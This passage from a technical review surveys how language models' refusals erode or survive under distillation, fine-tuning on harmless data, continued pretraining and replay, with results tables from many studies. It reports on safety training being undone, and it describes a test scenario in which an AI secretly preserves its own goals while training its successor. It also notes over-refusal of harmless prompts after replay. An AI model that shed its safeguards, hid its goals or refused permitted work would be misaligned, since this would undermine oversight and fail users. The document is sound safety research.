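Khanbayov and Kurban explain the zero loss at k = 2 in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. Adding the same constant to every kept logit changes the kept tokens' total probability but not the ratios between them, and the truncated loss depends only on those ratios. Lowering the logits of "Yes" and "However" by 1.79 turns the teacher's distribution into the student's, while the truncated loss stays at zero.

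They prove that the gradient of the truncated loss is exactly zero in the directions of the student's internal state that leave these ratios alone. The gradient of the full loss has an extra part:

∇L(full) = ∇L(top-k) + m_T Δ_T − m_S Δ_S

Here m is the probability that the teacher or the student assigns to tokens outside the kept set. Δ is the difference between the average output vectors of the kept tokens and the other tokens, with each average weighted by that model's probabilities. Training on the truncated loss never computes the last two terms. Updates made for other reasons can move probability out of the kept set, and the loss does not move it back, although omitting these terms does not itself cause the shift.

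In a real model, the gradient in those directions was about 10⁻¹⁵ of the total, which is rounding error. Khanbayov and Kurban then distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with k = 256. The teacher put 2.2% of its probability outside the kept set, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary and 7.8% for the truncated student at the end of training. With ordinary next-token loss on the text added, as in most recipes, the truncated student's share was 5.4%. The stray probability went mostly to common word fragments such as "re" and "un".

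Keeping only some of the teacher's tokens had a modest practical effect in off-policy training. Keeping 256 tokens gave a perplexity of 12.15 on new text, compared with 11.66 for the full distribution. For one pair of models, raising the number of tokens kept from 64 to 1,024 lowered the student's divergence from its teacher by 11%, but divergence varied almost twofold between pairs of models. For two Qwen3 pairs, keeping 1,024 tokens gave a slightly better perplexity than keeping all of them.

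The results were different for on-policy training. With k = 100, truncation raised the divergence by 8% at positions where the teacher's entropy was below the median. At the other positions, it raised the divergence from 0.59 with the full vocabulary to 4.03.

Common caveats should survive truncation to the top k tokens for most published values of k. No more than 16 tokens can each have a probability of 6% or higher at the same position, so a token that likely, such as "However", is always among the top 16, and the loss preserves its ratio to "Yes". A caveat with a probability of 0.1% could easily miss the cut, and the truncated loss would then neither preserve nor remove it. The total probability kept is a poor guide to whether the dropped tokens matter. Khanbayov and Kurban describe a tool-use study by Shen, Chen and Mao in which truncation kept 99.99% of the probability but dropped tokens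 critical to the decision.

### Restoring the tail

Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, show why truncated on-policy training can steadily move probability into the tail, the tokens outside the kept set. They trained student models with reverse KL on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. The gradients on the kept logits always sum to zero, so when some of these logits go down, others go up by the same total.

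Suppose a student assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two kept tokens and 0.2 to the tail, and the first token's probability is too high relative to the second's. A training step might lower the first logit by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. Before rescaling, the first token's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.543 and the second's rises from 0.2 to 0.221. Their combined weight falls while the tail's stays at 0.2, so rescaling raises the tail's share from 20% to 20.7%. If the first token's probability had been too low instead, the tail would have shrunk. Huang and Wei expect tail growth to be more common when the student is much weaker than the teacher.

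On-policy training then makes the problem worse. As the tail grows, the student more often picks tokens that the teacher would not, and the teacher's next-token predictions become uncertain on the resulting text. In one run, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from above 70% to below 20% as the tail grew to about 70%.

The proposed remedy adds one artificial token that carries all the probability outside the kept set. For the student with probabilities 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20, this changes the reverse KL from zero to 0.18 nats. With the extra token, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 38.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 33.4% under plain truncation. On a multiple-choice science exam, it scored 76.3% with the extra token and 23.1% under plain truncation, the latter being roughly what guessing would give.

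The extra token constrains the tail's total probability but not how that probability is distributed within the tail. The new loss equals the full reverse KL minus the student's tail probability times the divergence between the student's and teacher's tails. A rare caveat outside the top 16 is grouped with word fragments, and the loss ignores how much of the tail's probability it receives.

Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don’t Ignore the Tail*, keep the whole vocabulary and give the tail more weight. They split the forward KL into two parts:

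KL = KL(top) + α · KL(tail)

The first part compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the top K tokens, with the tail of remaining tokens combined into one extra entry. The second part compares the teacher's and student's tails after rescaling each to add up to one. This second part is then multiplied by β/(average α), where α is the teacher's tail probability, averaged over the text, and β is usually 2.

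For the same student with K = 1, the first part is 0.072 nats and the second is 0.038. If the average tail probability in the text is 0.2, the multiplier is 10, which raises the tail's share of the loss at this position from about a third to 84%. The new loss therefore penalizes the student much more heavily for giving "However" only a fifth of its tail probability when the teacher gives it three fifths.

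Reweighting does not change the best possible student, which still matches the teacher everywhere. Yet after training on about 2 billion tokens, students with the new loss had a lower KL divergence from the teacher on new text than students trained on the KL divergence itself. The students trained on the plain average had evidently not reached the minimum by then, and the extra weight on unlikely tokens helped the other students get closer to it. This kind of neglect comes from too few training steps.

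With K = 10, average scores on eight benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points across five pairs of models. The students' probabilities also matched actual frequencies better than under plain forward KL, while reverse KL gave the worst match. This is encouraging for honesty caveats, but Dasgupta and colleagues did not test any.

Developers can also avoid truncation by storing the teacher's final internal state and recomputing the full distribution from it. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the AI company DeepSeek does this. For Qwen3-8B, the stored state takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 for the top 256 tokens and 303,872 for all the logits. This method requires access to the teacher's weights.

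### Refusals lost on harmless data

When a student stops refusing, the simplest explanation is that its training prompts contain nothing to refuse. Truncation is an unlikely cause, because when a teacher refuses a dangerous request, the refusing token is normally its most probable one and stays in the target even at k = 1. Borderline requests are an exception, since k = 1 removes the refusals of a teacher that refuses only 30% of the time. A growing tail could also make refusals less reliable, along with everything else the student writes.

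In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller chat models of the same family: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into 3B. The prompts came from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The loss was half forward KL from the teacher, with no truncation in the formula, and half cross-entropy on Dolly's reference answers.

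They also varied the prompt template. The chat template surrounds each message with special tokens that mark who is speaking, while the plain version has only the text. At test time every model received the chat template. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, that each student complied with. Automated judges decided whether a response complied. The last column is for students fine-tuned on the reference answers without a teacher.

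| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat | Fine-tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

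Distillation with the chat template raised harmful compliance in every row. The students' answers to ordinary instructions moved closer to the reference answers, so a developer who checked only the intended task would have seen an improvement.

The last column is the most useful for finding the cause. Fine-tuning without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation to Qwen on both tests and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. That damage can't depend on how the distillation loss handled the teacher's probabilities, because the fine-tuned students were trained without them. Distillation did more damage in the other three rows, especially to Llama on HarmBench, so the teacher's signal sometimes made matters worse, even without truncation.

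Distillation with the plain template largely preserved refusals on SORRY-Bench when the test prompts used the chat template, but much less so when they were plain. Budathoki and colleagues found that, under plain prompts, these students complied with requests more often than the original models did, by 12.7 points for Qwen, 15.5 for Llama and 21.1 for Gemma. Under chat prompts, the changes ranged from −1.4 to 3.1 points. The format of the training prompts alone does not explain these losses. Students distilled with the chat template also lost more SORRY-Bench refusals under plain prompts than under chat prompts. On HarmBench, the Llama student distilled with the plain template complied slightly less often than the original under plain prompts and much more often under chat prompts.

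Gemma complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests when both the student and the teacher used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but in these results the combination seems to matter most. It is unclear why mismatched templates are so much safer.

Distillation can also change the refusal direction much more than quantization did in Kadadekar's tests, where the direction barely changed even in models that had lost many refusals. After distillation with the chat template, the students' refusal directions had cosine similarities to the originals of only 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. With the plain template, all three similarities were at least 0.97, but the Llama student's compliance with HarmBench requests still rose by 17.6 percentage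 points. As with quantization, a model can lose refusals even when its refusal direction is nearly unchanged.

### A training set built from refusals

Training on dangerous requests and good refusals can make a student model less safe, so missing prompts are not the whole explanation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned three chat models on the answers that a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on MultiJail, another multilingual set, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. "Simple refusals" means a second round of training with the teacher's more elaborate answers removed.

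| Student | Before | All answers | Simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's increase in unsafe answers disappeared in repeated runs, but Gemma's and Qwen's did not. Although *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately, copying the teacher's mistakes can't explain these increases. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts, so a perfect copy of it would have been safer than any of the original students.

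Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss of safety to "boundary" answers, which are harmless but engage with the request, for instance by discussing controversial history or carefully handling an unsafe role-play. An automated judge classified 33% of the teacher's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation and reduced Gemma's loss of safety.

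Since the loss was the same both times, this supports the view that the content of the answers matters. It is less clear that the boundary answers were responsible, because the filter also removed the tenth of answers that fit neither category, some of which may have been unsafe, and shrank the training set by more than 40%. Fewer examples usually mean fewer updates and less damage to what the student already knew. But scores on grade-school mathematics fell about as much as before, which is evidence against a general reduction in damage.

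A careful answer to a dangerous-sounding prompt may be hard for the student model to distinguish from compliance, because both begin by engaging with the request and cross-entropy trains the student to predict that opening. A training set can therefore contain thousands of dangerous prompts and still give little weight to refusing them.

None of these studies varied truncation and prompts separately. A direct test would distill the same student at several values of k, with and without dangerous prompts at each value, and count refusals. According to Zhang and colleagues, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous conference submission, found that students that learned from the teacher's probabilities lost about 50% more safety than those that learned only from its text. If truncated information were the main problem, learning from the probabilities should have done less damage, because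 they carry more information than the text.

### On-policy distillation as a repair

Distillation can also strengthen refusals when the teacher is safe and the prompts call for them. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make the teacher from the student. They add the refusal direction to the model's activations at every token, which produces a copy that refuses every request, including harmless ones. They then compare this copy with the original on 160 harmless prompts and select the 50 tokens whose probability is most consistently higher in the copy.

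The student then answers 100 harmful prompts, eight times each, and learns from the copy through a reverse KL restricted to those 50 tokens. This training includes no harmless prompts, so it gives the student no examples of refusing them. Like LongPPL for long documents, the method compares two predictions to decide which tokens count.

Average harmful compliance on seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3 4B. The drops were smaller for the Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which may be part of the reason. Average scores on general abilities changed by less than a point in all four models. These models already refused nearly all harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the method could restore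 refusals to a model that had lost most of them.

A full reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher, but a single term of it, S ln(S/T), is lowest when S is about 37% of T. Minimizing the restricted loss could therefore make the student less likely to refuse than the teacher. The test results suggest that this did not do much harm in practice.

A refusal rate measured just after training may not last. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested students again after further fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages and added refusal dialogues in its pretraining data. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the same kind of model with ordinary pretraining. All the models also received the usual safety training for chat models. The table gives average harmful compliance on four tests,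 in percent.

| Model | Before mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Student without distillation | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Student distilled off-policy | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| Student distilled on-policy | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Student distilled on-policy from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 |

Before the mathematics training, the off-policy and on-policy students were almost equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student complied three times as often. The on-policy student also kept its general abilities, averaging 48.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for the teacher.

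Shang and colleagues attribute the difference in safety to the on-policy text. On passages that the original student had written in response to harmful prompts, the on-policy student gave harmful words much lower probabilities than the off-policy student did. However, they used reverse KL for on-policy training and forward KL for off-policy training, so the two students differed in both training text and divergence. Zucchet and Linderman found that the direction of the divergence caused the difference in entropy, and it could also partly explain the difference in safety.

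In the same experiment, Shang and colleagues kept only the student's top k tokens and renormalized, and the safe behavior still transferred. So truncation doesn't prevent a student from learning to refuse when the prompts give it the chance, at least when the student selects the tokens.

The method also worked with larger students from another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, Llama 3 8B complied with 11.9% of harmful requests with distillation from the small teacher and 16.7% without it. Shang and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. With 10% harmful examples, it complied with 51.0% of requests in a separate test, compared with 57.4% without distillation. At 20% and above, distillation no longer helped, although the teacher itself still complied with only 23.2% of requests at that level.

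## Refusals forgotten during fine-tuning and continued pretraining

In the distillation experiments, models sometimes lost as many refusals through ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher as through distillation. Companies routinely fine-tune finished chat models on customer emails, legal documents or code, usually without wanting to change how the models answer dangerous requests.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. They trained two chat models for a single pass over public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain ordinary instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which adds pictures. They then used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage judged harmful.

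| Model | New data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Safety also fell more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds. Because a refusal rate is an average, it can hide the worst categories.

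Adding refusals to the new data can reduce this forgetting without eliminating it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Since the rate was no lower with 1,000 examples than with 250, a shortage of examples can't be the whole problem.

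### What a weight of zero explains

Fine-tuning replaces the data that the loss averages over. If the new data contains no dangerous requests, their weight wₖ in the average falls to zero.

This explains why training doesn't repair damaged refusals, but not why the damage occurs. A model that fits the new data and refuses exactly as before has as low a loss as one that fits the new data and never refuses. Which of the two emerges depends on how training changes the parameters that both behaviors share. Let g be the gradient of the average loss on the new data, gₛ the gradient of the loss on examples of refusal, and η the step size. One step of gradient descent changes the refusal loss by roughly

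ΔLₛ ≈ −η (g · gₛ)

The step strengthens refusals when the dot product is positive and weakens them when it is negative. The dot product can be negative even if the training data contains no refusals. Ordinary instruction data may well make it negative, because nearly every answer in that data begins by doing what the user asked.

The choice of new data therefore matters, even when the weight on refusals is zero in every case. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming, and 6.2% after labeling movie reviews as positive or negative.

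### Refusals as a stock phrase

Models often refuse harmful requests less after further training, even when their earlier training included safety examples. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace part of the problem to the wording of those examples. They gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening began about 1% of answers to harmless instructions but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

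They call such refusals an outlier mode, meaning a response that is improbable under the pretrained model and hardly varies with the request. If this is right, learning to refuse should resemble learning to produce any arbitrary sentence on cue. To test this, they fine-tuned a model on harmless and harmful instructions, with three kinds of target for the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a natural response that explained what was wrong with the particular request.

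The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps and reproduced them almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts outside its training data. The overlap between its outputs and the natural responses stayed much lower. The similarity between the two fixed sentences supports the outlier account. The lower overlap is weaker evidence, because a good response can share few words with the reference.

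Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly training on each target would change Llama 3 8B. For each target, they used the same four harmful prompts and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the output head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the fixed refusal's gradient.

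| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A loss of 6.74 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1% per token, and a loss of 1.23 to about 29%. Learning the fixed refusal therefore requires a large change to the model, while the natural response is close to what it might have written anyway. A smaller change could plausibly be forgotten more slowly, but the gradient only measures how much the model has to learn. The natural responses also differ from the fixed refusal in length, probability and connection to the request, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients can't separate these effects.

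### Fixed and natural targets after further training

More direct evidence comes from training models in two stages. Zhang and colleagues first trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying the kind of response to the harmful instructions between runs. They then trained the models on 10,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, with no safety examples. In the table, "chat-model answers" are the answers that the chat version of the same model ordinarily gives. The second and third numerical columns show the percentage of answers to AdvBench requests that were harmful after the first and second stages, respectively. The last column is the percentage of safe answers after the second stage divided by the percentage after the first.

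| Model | Target | After safety training | After Alpaca | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chat-model answers | 46.5 | 63.8 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural responses | 28.8 | 58.7 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat-model answers | 18.3 | 73.2 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural responses | 10.5 | 70.1 | 33% |
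| Llama 3 8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Chat-model answers | 37.7 | 68.7 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural responses | 35.1 | 60.6 | 61% |

Natural responses gave the lowest rate of harmful answers at both stages in all three models. Part of their advantage after training on Alpaca came from a lower starting rate. In Qwen, the rate rose by 29.9 points with natural responses and by 25.6 with fixed refusals. All three models kept a larger share of their safe answers with natural responses than with fixed refusals, though Qwen kept a still larger share with the chat model's own answers. Even with natural responses, the models gave harmful answers to 59% to 70% of the requests after Alpaca.

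The same pattern appeared when the second stage used grade-school mathematics. Llama's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses. Before this stage, the two versions refused about the same share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, so the natural responses hadn't made the model refuse everything.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the natural responses for Llama averaged 117 words, while a fixed refusal is usually a sentence or two. If the loss averages over tokens, 1,000 long responses get several times the weight of 1,000 short ones, so the experiment changed the weight of safety training as well as its wording. A cleaner test would match the targets in length. Still, the number of safety examples was the same each time, so that number alone is a poor guide to how well refusals will survive further training,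 which also depends on the form of the target.

The gains were smaller in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. When they chose more natural answers as the better ones, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca was only 2 to 4 points lower than with the usual pairs. With the usual pairs, Mistral gave harmful answers 0.06% of the time after safety training and 75.4% of the time after Alpaca, so its almost perfect score after safety training did not predict the later result.

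Zhang and colleagues also tested whether refusals were more likely to last if the safety-trained model's responses had low perplexity, meaning that the original model found them probable. Within a single combination of model and data, lower perplexity went with better retention (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67). Across all combinations, the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity explained about 8% of the variation. Reducing perplexity below about 3 brought no proportional benefit. They recommend using perplexity to screen possible targets, but not as a replacement for testing refusals.

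### The last text before instruction training

Developers use continued pretraining to teach a model a new language or field, and it uses far more text than most fine-tuning. The most direct way to test its effect on refusals would be to take a chat model that refuses reliably, train it on ordinary web text and count its refusals again. Several studies come close by changing the pretraining text and measuring how well the refusals the model learns afterwards survive.

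In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had seen 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six then received the same instruction training, which included refusals. Afterwards, the web and safety copies differed by only about a point on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

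Then Lu and colleagues trained them with DPO on general preference data that didn't target safety. They also trained two copies on both safety text and a second kind of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell during DPO, measured on three sets of harmful requests.

| Final pretraining text | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
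|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Web, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety, then web | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to continued pretraining. Both models saw the same text, but the one that finished with web text lost 15 points more on average. Another 500 million tokens of ordinary text removed the protection the safety text would otherwise have given. Measuring refusal rates before DPO would not have revealed this difference between the web and safety copies.

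The result also held under reinforcement learning. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both learned to solve about 59% of the problems. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. A second model family, Pythia, showed a similar gap under DPO, although its copies started with different refusal rates.

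A copy of the model trained on discussions of values and AI governance gained no consistent protection, even though its training text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety copy's. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that stock refusals are fragile, though the two kinds of text differed in many other ways.

The protection depended on the safety text's share of pretraining. It was about 9 points when the 500 million tokens amounted to 1% of the earlier text, 3 points at 0.1%, and half a point at about 0.01%. The 3-point result varied too much between runs to distinguish it from zero. For a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% share would mean 40 billion tokens of safety text.

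The protected model also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. When a classifier scored the answers for harm, the web and safety copies differed weakly at most. So the safety text may have partly preserved a general readiness to refuse.

### Safety throughout pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed much more of the pretraining data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, gave each the usual safety training and then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics. Before this fine-tuning, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The table shows the percentage they complied with afterwards, as the researchers added one kind of data after another.

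| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6 |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1 |
| Plus educational text about why harm is wrong | 20.0 |

Removing harmful text made the model less robust, possibly because it never learned to recognize what it should refuse. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Beyond Safe Data*, 2026) found a related problem in an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement about how to cause a harmful effect but kept statements about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, their small model still complied with 43.2% of requests for ways to cause harm, evidently by reversing the statements about side effects it had learned.

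Maini and colleagues also inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining, which lowered compliance after the mathematics training to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only during instruction training, compliance was about 30%. However, Li and colleagues point out that the tag is much less effective without a decoding method that discards continuations likely to produce the tag.

The distillation study by Shang and colleagues supports the general result, since their safety-pretrained teacher, from the same project, kept nearly all its refusals after mathematics training. Refusals seem to last better when the model has learned about harm from a large amount of text before its final safety training. This takes more work than adding a few hundred refusals at the end, and Maini and colleagues generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

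### When further training changed nothing

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report a result that seems to contradict this. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. After giving all four the same safety training, they trained them on 728 million tokens of harmless Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. None of the four went back to behaving as it had before safety training.

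In their test, a model chooses between two written actions. In one scenario, an AI system can either train its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. Before safety training, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, while the model pretrained with about 1% extra text about well-behaved AI systems chose it 9% of the time. After safety training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

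The 9% model is a poor test of reversion because it had no worse behavior to revert to. The ordinary model is a better test because it could have gone back towards 45%. It didn't, so the lack of reversion can't be attributed to the special pretraining.

Several differences could reconcile this result with the others. The most important is probably that choosing an action differs from refusing. Both actions are already written out, so the model only has to select one, whereas a refusal depends on how the model begins its own answer. Wang and Bagci similarly found that compression impaired models' ability to write an answer more than their ability to choose one.

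The new data was also similar to earlier training data. Tice and colleagues reused multiple-choice questions from an earlier stage of training, this time in chat format. Because the test was also multiple-choice, this training may have helped preserve the model's ability to answer it. The Python exercises came from the same family of data sets as the earlier instruction training. If a model already predicts such data well, the gradient g is small, and even a long run may barely move the parameters in the directions that matter.

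The safety training was also more extensive, with about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 preference pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful prompts. More varied training may produce longer-lasting behavior, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate this effect. Counting ordinary refusals in the models that Tice and colleagues released, before and after training on the same 728 million tokens, would help answer this question.

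The stability did not hold when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four models became broadly misaligned, and the extra text about well-behaved AI systems gave no consistent protection.

### Replaying refusals

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Replay, one of its basic methods, mixes stored examples of an old task into training on the new one. Replaying examples of refusals gives them a positive weight in the training loss again, and developers can set that weight separately from the number of examples.

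Suppose a developer adds 250 safety examples to 5,000 mathematics problems and averages the loss over all of them. The safety examples then get about 4.8% of the weight if every example counts equally. Dark experience replay (DER) instead takes a separate average over the stored examples:

L = L_new + λ · mean ‖z(x) − zₛ(x)‖²

Here z(x) denotes the current model's logits on a stored example x, and zₛ(x) denotes the safety-trained model's logits, saved before fine-tuning. The second term has weight λ whether the store holds 50 examples or 5,000, so DER is a simple case of a reweighted loss.

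A-GEM, another method, uses the dot product from the earlier formula. If g · gₛ is negative on the stored examples, it replaces the gradient with

g − (g · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖²) gₛ

With g = (1, −0.5) and gₛ = (0, 1), the result is (1, 0). This step still improves the new task and, to a first approximation, no longer raises the refusal loss on the stored examples.

Alssum and colleagues compared these methods with several others on Llama 2 7B. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests, then accuracy on the new task.

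| Method | Mathematics | Movie reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0; 24.8 | 6.2; 95.4 | 46.4; 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5; 22.0 | 0.7; 94.4 | 0.5; 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9; 22.6 | 1.6; 95.4 | 0.4; 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2; 22.0 | 0.2; 87.3 | 0.0; 20.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7; 20.4 | 2.1; 94.5 | 4.3; 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8; 23.8 | 1.6; 92.2 | 8.7; 8.5 |
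| Model merging | 16.0; 22.8 | 2.2; 90.4 | 9.3; 14.6 |

The first three methods listed after ordinary fine-tuning all store safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the new data, and they kept unsafe answers below 2% on every task. The loss in accuracy was usually small. On mathematics, DER solved 14 fewer problems out of 500 than ordinary fine-tuning (2.8 percentage points), a difference that could be due to chance. But refresh learning, which adds a step of deliberate unlearning, lost 8 points on movie reviews.

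Elastic weight consolidation stores no examples. It penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for safety training:

L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢˢ)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to parameter i, and θᵢˢ is that parameter's value after safety training. The method protected refusals poorly on mathematics and more than halved accuracy on Python.

Learning without forgetting better helps explain why refusals are lost. It also uses no safety examples during fine-tuning, but it penalizes changes in the model's final internal state on the new task's prompts. Dangerous requests therefore still have zero weight in the loss, yet unsafe answers stayed below 5%. Limiting the model's drift on ordinary prompts was enough to preserve most refusals. Zero weight leaves refusals unprotected, but they disappear only if training also moves the model in a harmful direction.

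Replay may need few stored examples. In a harder setting, where a tenth of the new mathematics data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues reduced DER's store from 250 examples to 50, and unsafe answers rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. One likely reason, at least for replay with ordinary cross-entropy, is that a stored refusal has little effect on training while the model still refuses well, and more as the refusal weakens. The gradient on the refusing token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5.

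It is less clear why Qi and colleagues gained so little from 1,000 examples. They suggest that instruction training on safety examples may not match the reinforcement learning from human feedback that had aligned GPT-3.5. Alssum and colleagues, by contrast, replayed examples from the same data that had taught their model to refuse. DER's separate weighting is probably not the main reason for the difference, because mixing safety examples into the mathematics data also cut unsafe answers from 76.7% to 5.8% in the harder setting.

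Replay can make a model too cautious. After the harder mathematics training, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The last figure is low partly because that model complied with almost everything. A developer who measured only unsafe answers would prefer DER, but might choose differently after counting needless refusals.

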